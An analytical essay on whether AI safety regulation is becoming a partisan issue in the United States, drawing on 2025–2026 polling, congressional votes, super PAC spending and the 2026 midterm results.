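By 1984 the nuclear freeze was one party's cause in Washington, although most Americans, including many Reagan voters, still wanted it. Anyone checking whether the same is happening to AI safety therefore has to look at voters and politicians separately. Each party's supporters can be compared on how worried they are about AI, how far they support rules for it, and which party they trust on it, and politicians on how they vote and who funds their campaigns.

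For most of these measures, the useful number is the party gap, which is the share of Democrats who hold a view minus the share of Republicans who do. A gap that grows because one party's support falls after its leaders speak is a much worse sign than a gap that was always there.

### Biden's executive order and its repeal

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Companies that trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations had to tell the government and share the results of their safety tests. The order also told agencies to guard against algorithmic discrimination and to work out how employers should protect workers when they introduce AI. It therefore combined demands from AI safety advocates, anti-discrimination groups and labour groups in a single document issued by a Democratic president.

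The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal the order, saying that it imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed his own order, which called for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

One explanation is that AI safety advocates created this opposition by working through a single administration. Officials could write the rules without persuading any Republican, so no Republican had a reason to defend them later. Many conservatives also first heard of government safety tests as something Biden wanted.

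The repeal is weak evidence for this, because Trump revoked dozens of Biden's other orders on the same day and would probably have included this one whatever advocates had done. The platform is better evidence, since it singled out AI. But its complaint about left-wing ideas fits the order's sections on discrimination better than those on dangerous models. The AI Safety Institute, which Biden's officials set up to test such models, survived under a new name. Some of the opposition was commercial. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave Biden's AI policy as one of their reasons for backing Trump in 2024, and they would probably have disliked the same rules from a Republican.

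Advocates had few alternatives in 2023, since a law would have needed Republican votes they were unlikely to get quickly. But the executive order lasted less than 15 months, which is a reason not to count such orders as lasting wins.

### How worried each party's voters are

*Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) described worries about AI in November 2025 as widespread "without an anchor in one party". A Pew Research Center poll released that month found that nearly identical shares of Republicans and Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*).

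Two national polls from autumn 2026 found larger differences. The AP-NORC Center interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September, and *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the results. ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults between 9 and 13 October, asking whether particular dangers were a "high risk" as AI grows. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (The Pulse of NH) reports those figures.

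| View | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| AI is bad for society | ABC/Post/Ipsos | 63% | 47% | 16 |
| High risk of people losing the ability to decide without AI | ABC/Post/Ipsos | 68% | 55% | 13 |
| High risk of more economic inequality | ABC/Post/Ipsos | 66% | 36% | 30 |
| High risk of human extinction | ABC/Post/Ipsos | 40% | 24% | 16 |
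| Against a new data centre in their community | ABC/Post/Ipsos | 81% | 58% | 23 |

These results don't show that the gap has grown since 2025, because Pew asked a different question. A change is plausible, though, because Trump had angrily attacked "doomers" online in mid-September and has called warnings about AI a hoax.

Democrats were about 1.7 times as likely as Republicans to see a high risk of extinction (40% to 24%) and about 1.8 times as likely to see a high risk of inequality (66% to 36%), so by this measure the two risks divide the parties almost equally. The gap in percentage points is much smaller for extinction (16 points, compared with 30 for inequality), partly because fewer people in either party see a high risk of it. Pollsters also put several of the questions to only half the sample, which increases the sampling error. If about 400 people from each party answered the extinction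 question, its 16-point gap could be off by six or seven points either way. An error of that size would not eliminate the gap, but it means that the difference between a 13-point gap and a 16-point gap could be due to chance.

Majorities in both parties saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs and that it would hack secure computer systems. An alliance with unions could therefore talk about job losses without losing most Republicans. It might lose them if it treated job losses and inequality as one subject, because only about a third of Republicans share the fear of growing inequality.

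Neither poll's published summary gives a party breakdown for biased AI decisions about jobs, loans or housing. The "woke AI" order shows where Republican leaders stand, but Republican voters may differ from them. The nearest evidence is from Georgia, where The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) commissioned a telephone poll of 1,000 likely voters between 7 and 15 October. It found 51% against police surveillance cameras, which anti-discrimination groups often oppose, and 43% in favour, with more opposition among Democrats. Some Republicans also object for their own reasons, including one who told the newspaper, "you can't just spy on the people". Surveillance may therefore be easier to campaign on across parties than bias in hiring, but one state's poll about cameras is weak evidence for that.

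Republicans also disagree among themselves. In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, 80% of Republicans who identified with Trump's MAGA movement approved of how he was handling AI, but only 49% of other Republicans did. MAGA Republicans were the group most in favour of building data centres, at 53%. One poll cannot show whether they adopted Trump's position, as research on party cues would predict, or whether people who already liked the technology industry's plans also tend to like Trump.

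### How far each party's voters want rules

Most voters in both parties want more AI regulation. In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, 80% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI. In Georgia, 82% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted the government to do more, rather than leave companies to regulate themselves.

The gap between the parties is smaller when pollsters ask about keeping existing rules rather than adding new ones. In September 2025, Gallup found that 80% of adults wanted the government to "maintain rules for AI safety and data security", even if this slowed AI down. A statement on AI from the Economic Policy Institute cites polling that puts support for keeping existing AI security rules at 88% among Democrats and 79% among Republicans. People who dislike new regulation can still agree to keep existing rules, so campaigners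 who cite the 79% as support for a new licensing law would be overstating the evidence.

An AP-NORC poll asked about aims instead of rules. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and the parties hardly differed on this or on protecting workers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), Republicans cared more about economic growth and competing with China, while Democrats cared more about the environment. These results are encouraging for an alliance between AI safety advocates and unions, because their main aims are among the least partisan. But politicians can support human control of AI in principle and still oppose the bills meant to secure it.

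By these figures, AI regulation had not become one party's cause among voters by October 2026. Voters in both parties had also supported the Green New Deal's ideas before most of them had heard of it. AI has had far more publicity than the Green New Deal had then, so the Republican majorities are somewhat more impressive, but none of the questions named a politician who wanted the rules. The figure to watch is the share of Republicans who think the government does too little, which is 54%. If it fell to 40% within a year while the Democrats' share stayed at 80%, that would look much like what happened to the Green New Deal.

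### Which party voters trust on AI

September polls on which party people trust more on AI seem to contradict each other. In a New York Times/Siena poll released on 15 September, 42% of voters trusted Republicans more and 40% trusted Democrats more. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, notes that the difference was within the margin of error, but that AI was the only issue on which Republicans led. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a "significant advantage" for Democrats, based on a survey of 1,074 likely voters on 16, 17 and 20 September. This is more surprising because Rasmussen's polls usually favour Republicans. AP-NORC then found that 23% trusted Democrats more, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

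Much of the disagreement may come from the answer choices pollsters offered. Only 18% of voters in the New York Times/Siena poll didn't choose a party, so many people with no real view on AI probably named the party they vote for. When a pollster lets people reject both parties, a large share do so.

The ABC/Post/Ipsos poll is more informative because the pollsters had asked the question before. In April, Americans were about evenly split over which party they trusted more on AI. By October, Democrats led by 26% to 19%, a difference larger than sampling error would normally produce. But 49% still trusted neither party, so a Republican could still compete for those voters.

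### How legislators vote

One measure of partisanship in Congress is the share of Democrats who vote for a bill minus the share of Republicans who do. The gap was only seven points in the Senate's 1963 vote on the test-ban treaty. For AI, a good test would be a vote on a bill that requires audits or safety tests and could pass. The 99–1 vote against pre-emption in 2025 is a poor test because the outcome was already certain.

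The sponsors of AI bills are weaker evidence, and so far they do not divide neatly by party. A Republican, Jay Obernolte, and a Democrat, Lori Trahan, introduced the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in the House. Demand Progress and more than 130 other groups, including the service workers' union SEIU, asked leaders of both parties to reject it because they said it would stop states from regulating AI. Trump wants to pre-empt state AI laws, but evidently support for doing so is not limited to Republicans. Representative Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, has meanwhile introduced a safety bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks.

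House Democrats set up a commission on AI in December 2025, without Republican members. It planned to develop its expertise "in partnership" with AI companies, so Democratic leaders were not in open conflict with the industry at the time. A body like this can still make an issue more partisan, because Republicans receive its proposals as finished Democratic policy.

Several current and incoming Republican governors also favour AI rules. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, backed a "Citizen Bill of Rights for AI" with privacy protections and limits on data centres, according to Common Dreams' *‘What Oligarchy Looks Like’* (2026). Byron Donalds, his elected successor, also supported state AI regulation. They do not vote in Congress, but a Republican senator can point to them when someone calls such rules left-wing.

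### Where the money went

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy in the 2026 elections. Two former congressmen, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, lead Public First, which wants stricter rules. It has received $20 million from Anthropic and money from undisclosed donors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). Leading the Future wants light federal rules that replace state ones. Its donors include Andreessen and the OpenAI president Greg Brockman.

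Both networks gave to both parties, so their spending does not show that either side of the argument belongs to one party. By June, the three candidates who had benefited most from Leading the Future were all Democrats, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered With AI Industry’s*. But Leading the Future's largest donors, Andreessen and Horowitz, gave $116 million over the election cycle, mainly to help Republicans, as Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*.

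Many of the advertisements barely mentioned AI. One for Maloy quoted Trump's praise of her. Leading the Future called a Texas candidate a "Trump conservative" and spoke only of American technology investment. Voters who saw these advertisements learned little about which party wants AI rules, so the money probably influenced candidates more than public opinion.

The groups' opponents did more to attach party labels. In April 2026, the Tech Oversight Project and 13 other organisations, including AI safety groups, published *Disavow Support from Trump-Backed AI Super PACs*, a letter asking several Democrats in Congress to reject Leading the Future's endorsement. The letter pointed to Leading the Future's connections with the Trump administration, which was a sensible way to embarrass Democrats. But a Republican who read it would learn that people who want AI rules regard Trump's friends as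 the enemy. The signatories could have made the same complaint about billionaires without mentioning Trump.

The most expensive fight was inside the Democratic Party. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress. To appeal to liberal voters, it attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company that supplies the immigration authorities. He lost the primary in June, even though Public First spent $15 million to help him and Leading the Future spent $8 million to stop him. These figures, and those in the table, come from NDTV Profit.

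| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 17 | 48 |
| Elected | 10 (59%) | 41 (85%), with two races undecided |
| Bores primary | $15 million for him | $8 million against him |

Leading the Future has the better record, but many of the candidates it backed were in safe seats and would have won anyway. Some of them also disagree with it. For example, Donalds endorsed the state rules that its funders oppose after it had spent over $2 million on advertisements for him. Its victory over Bores also led OpenAI employees to protest and Brockman to drop a planned donation of $25 million. In October Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. If other Democrats follow him, Leading the Future will depend more on Republican money, and the dispute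 over AI rules will look more partisan.

### Whether AI decided the midterms

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November. Several winners had campaigned against data centres, including Sherrod Brown, who took a Senate seat in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, who beat the Republican governor of Texas, Greg Abbott. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety bills, and Manny Rutinel, who co-wrote Colorado's AI Act, won House seats with Public First's help. In South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024, the Republican senator Darline Graham lost despite more than $4 million from Leading the Future and its allies.

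Campaigners quickly attributed all this to AI. Bores called an alliance with the worst parts of the industry "kryptonite for a campaign". Carson said Graham's defeat showed that supporting data centres cannot help a candidate. They may be right about some races, but both have an obvious interest in politicians believing them.

Surveys of voters give a more complicated picture:

- NBC's exit poll, a survey of people who had just voted, found that two-thirds thought AI would do society more harm than good.
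- The CBS exit poll found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important one. Most people who opposed a data centre in their community voted for Democrats. Most Republicans opposed one too, and still voted Republican, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).
- Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, found after the election that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%, according to Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*.

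The CBS and Cygnal figures are compatible. A voter can call data centres, prices, health care and immigration all major factors, but can name only one as the main factor. The CBS question was also about data centres specifically, which someone may oppose because they use a lot of water and electricity, without worrying about AI.

Trump's unpopularity is a simpler explanation for the results. *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats' midterm victory* (Edwards-Levy, 2026) reports that Democratic voters were united against him but split over which issues mattered most. The president's party also usually loses seats in midterms. Two governors, Abbott in Texas and the Democrat Josh Shapiro in Pennsylvania, had both become more sceptical of data centres before the vote, but Abbott lost and Shapiro won. Other big donors did no better than the AI industry. Elon Musk spent about $224 million to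 help Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races. To show that AI changed the outcome, researchers would have to compare similar districts in which candidates did and did not campaign on it.

Local ballots are better evidence of what people think, because people voted on data centres directly. Opponents of development won 40 of 41 such contests in November. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said that Democratic and Republican areas did not vote very differently. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that supports data centres, cautions that 21 of the restrictions that passed were in Ohio, and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules. The votes also concerned buildings rather than AI models, so they are weak evidence of whether people support audits or a pause.

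Politicians may act on the popular explanation even if it is wrong. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters more than the industry's money. If Republicans share that fear, some will move towards supporting rules, as Donalds did, and the issue will become less partisan. But Democrats who think the issue of AI won them the election have a reason to keep it as their own. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, a possible presidential candidate in 2028, attacked technology billionaires for building bunkers while warning of human extinction. Similar speeches about climate change may have helped to turn Republican voters away from that cause.

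### Campaigns that court both parties

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which organised *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, has made the most visible attempt to keep both parties involved. It planned a "Pro-Human Assembly" for 15 September 2026 with Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon. The other announced speakers included the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, the progressive Democrat Greg Casar, a Catholic archbishop, the president of the National Association of Evangelicals and several labour leaders. *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* (Curi, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic over safety fears, was also due to speak.

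A Republican who sees Bannon on the programme has less reason to think of AI safety as a Democratic cause. But Bannon and Blackburn had already broken with the White House on AI, so their presence does not show that the party's leaders were changing their position. Unions also bring their own political aims to such events. Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers told Axios beforehand that she wanted Democratic politicians to put safety on a par with innovation, because it could help "turn the tide" in the election. A conservative speaker could agree with her about AI and still not want to help Democrats win.

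Humans First tries to persuade conservatives through other conservatives. In May 2026, it led an open letter asking Trump for an executive order requiring companies to test their most advanced models before release. The signatories included Bannon, the Tea Party activist Amy Kremer, dozens of pastors and regional activists, and a member of FLI's staff, according to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*. The signatories compared such tests with the controls on nuclear material and the certification of aircraft. The order they requested is close to Biden's without the sections on discrimination and labour, and the next president could revoke it just as easily.

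Instead of giving them a mandatory rule, Trump signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies in late September, under which the companies would police themselves. In October, Humans First published an "America First AI Policy" platform that proposed export controls and visa restrictions, Gold (2026) reported in *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*. Controls on exporting advanced chips can serve safety directly. Visa restrictions are closer to a separate cause, and proposing them may reassure conservative readers but will put off many people on the left, including some whom the group's organisers are trying to recruit.

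Humans First is conservative but has still been accused of partisanship. In July, the conservative website Townhall published *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (Curtis, 2026). The headline presents conservative criticism of AI as a front for the left. The charge is hard to disprove, especially for a group that also employs someone to work with progressives. Groups in this position would do well to publish their donors and describe their work with the other side openly before a hostile journalist reports on them.

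Separate conservative and progressive groups have an advantage over one organisation that tries to speak to everyone, because each can use its own language and neither has to defend the other's views on immigration or taxes. This works only if both ask for the same clause. If one group proposed an export control bill and the other a workers' rights bill, Congress would have two partisan proposals instead of a shared one.

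### Campaigns that chose the Democrats

Other groups think waiting for Republicans wastes an opportunity. Tomorrow Together, a Democratic organisation, spent $6.5 million on candidates who wanted more regulation of AI. After the midterms it announced $1.1 million for research on how to talk to voters about AI, according to Riccardi's *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028*. Rob Flaherty, one of its founders, said that voters did not know whom to trust on AI at the start of the election cycle. He thinks Trump's opposition to regulation has since given Democrats the lead. The group also expects more AI incidents and wants to be ready to respond.

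Progressives made a similar case before the election. *Big AI is Blitzing Washington*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, urged Democrats to "own this issue", arguing that voters in both parties want guardrails and are waiting for a party to say so. *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reported that Guardrails Action warned politicians in October that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety rules. Such a threat need not be partisan if a group also carries it out against Democrats. But Shaunna Thomas, who founded Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that opposes Leading the Future, blamed the Trump administration and Republicans by name for siding with the technology industry.

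Choosing a side has advantages. Trump has rejected binding rules, so AI safety advocates who insist on his party's agreement may get nothing before 2029. A party that has campaigned on an issue also has more reason to act on it when it wins. Democrats will now decide which bills come to a vote, and they can hold hearings and subpoena executives without Republican help.

They can't pass a law that way. After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate and told supporters of regulation to build a broad coalition. He would prefer the bill to fail, or at least to be weak, but he is right about the votes. Trump could also veto any bill that passed. A Democratic president elected in 2028 could restore Biden's order on the first day, and a Republican successor could revoke it again.

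Groups that want Democrats to win also have different interests from groups that want AI rules. Suppose 15 Republican senators offered in 2027 to support a mandatory testing bill. AI safety advocates would be delighted, since the bill could then pass. A Democratic strategist might be less pleased, because voters would no longer see much difference between the parties on AI and the advantage Flaherty describes would shrink. Someone deciding whether to work with a group that wants Democrats to win could ask whether it would publicly praise those senators.
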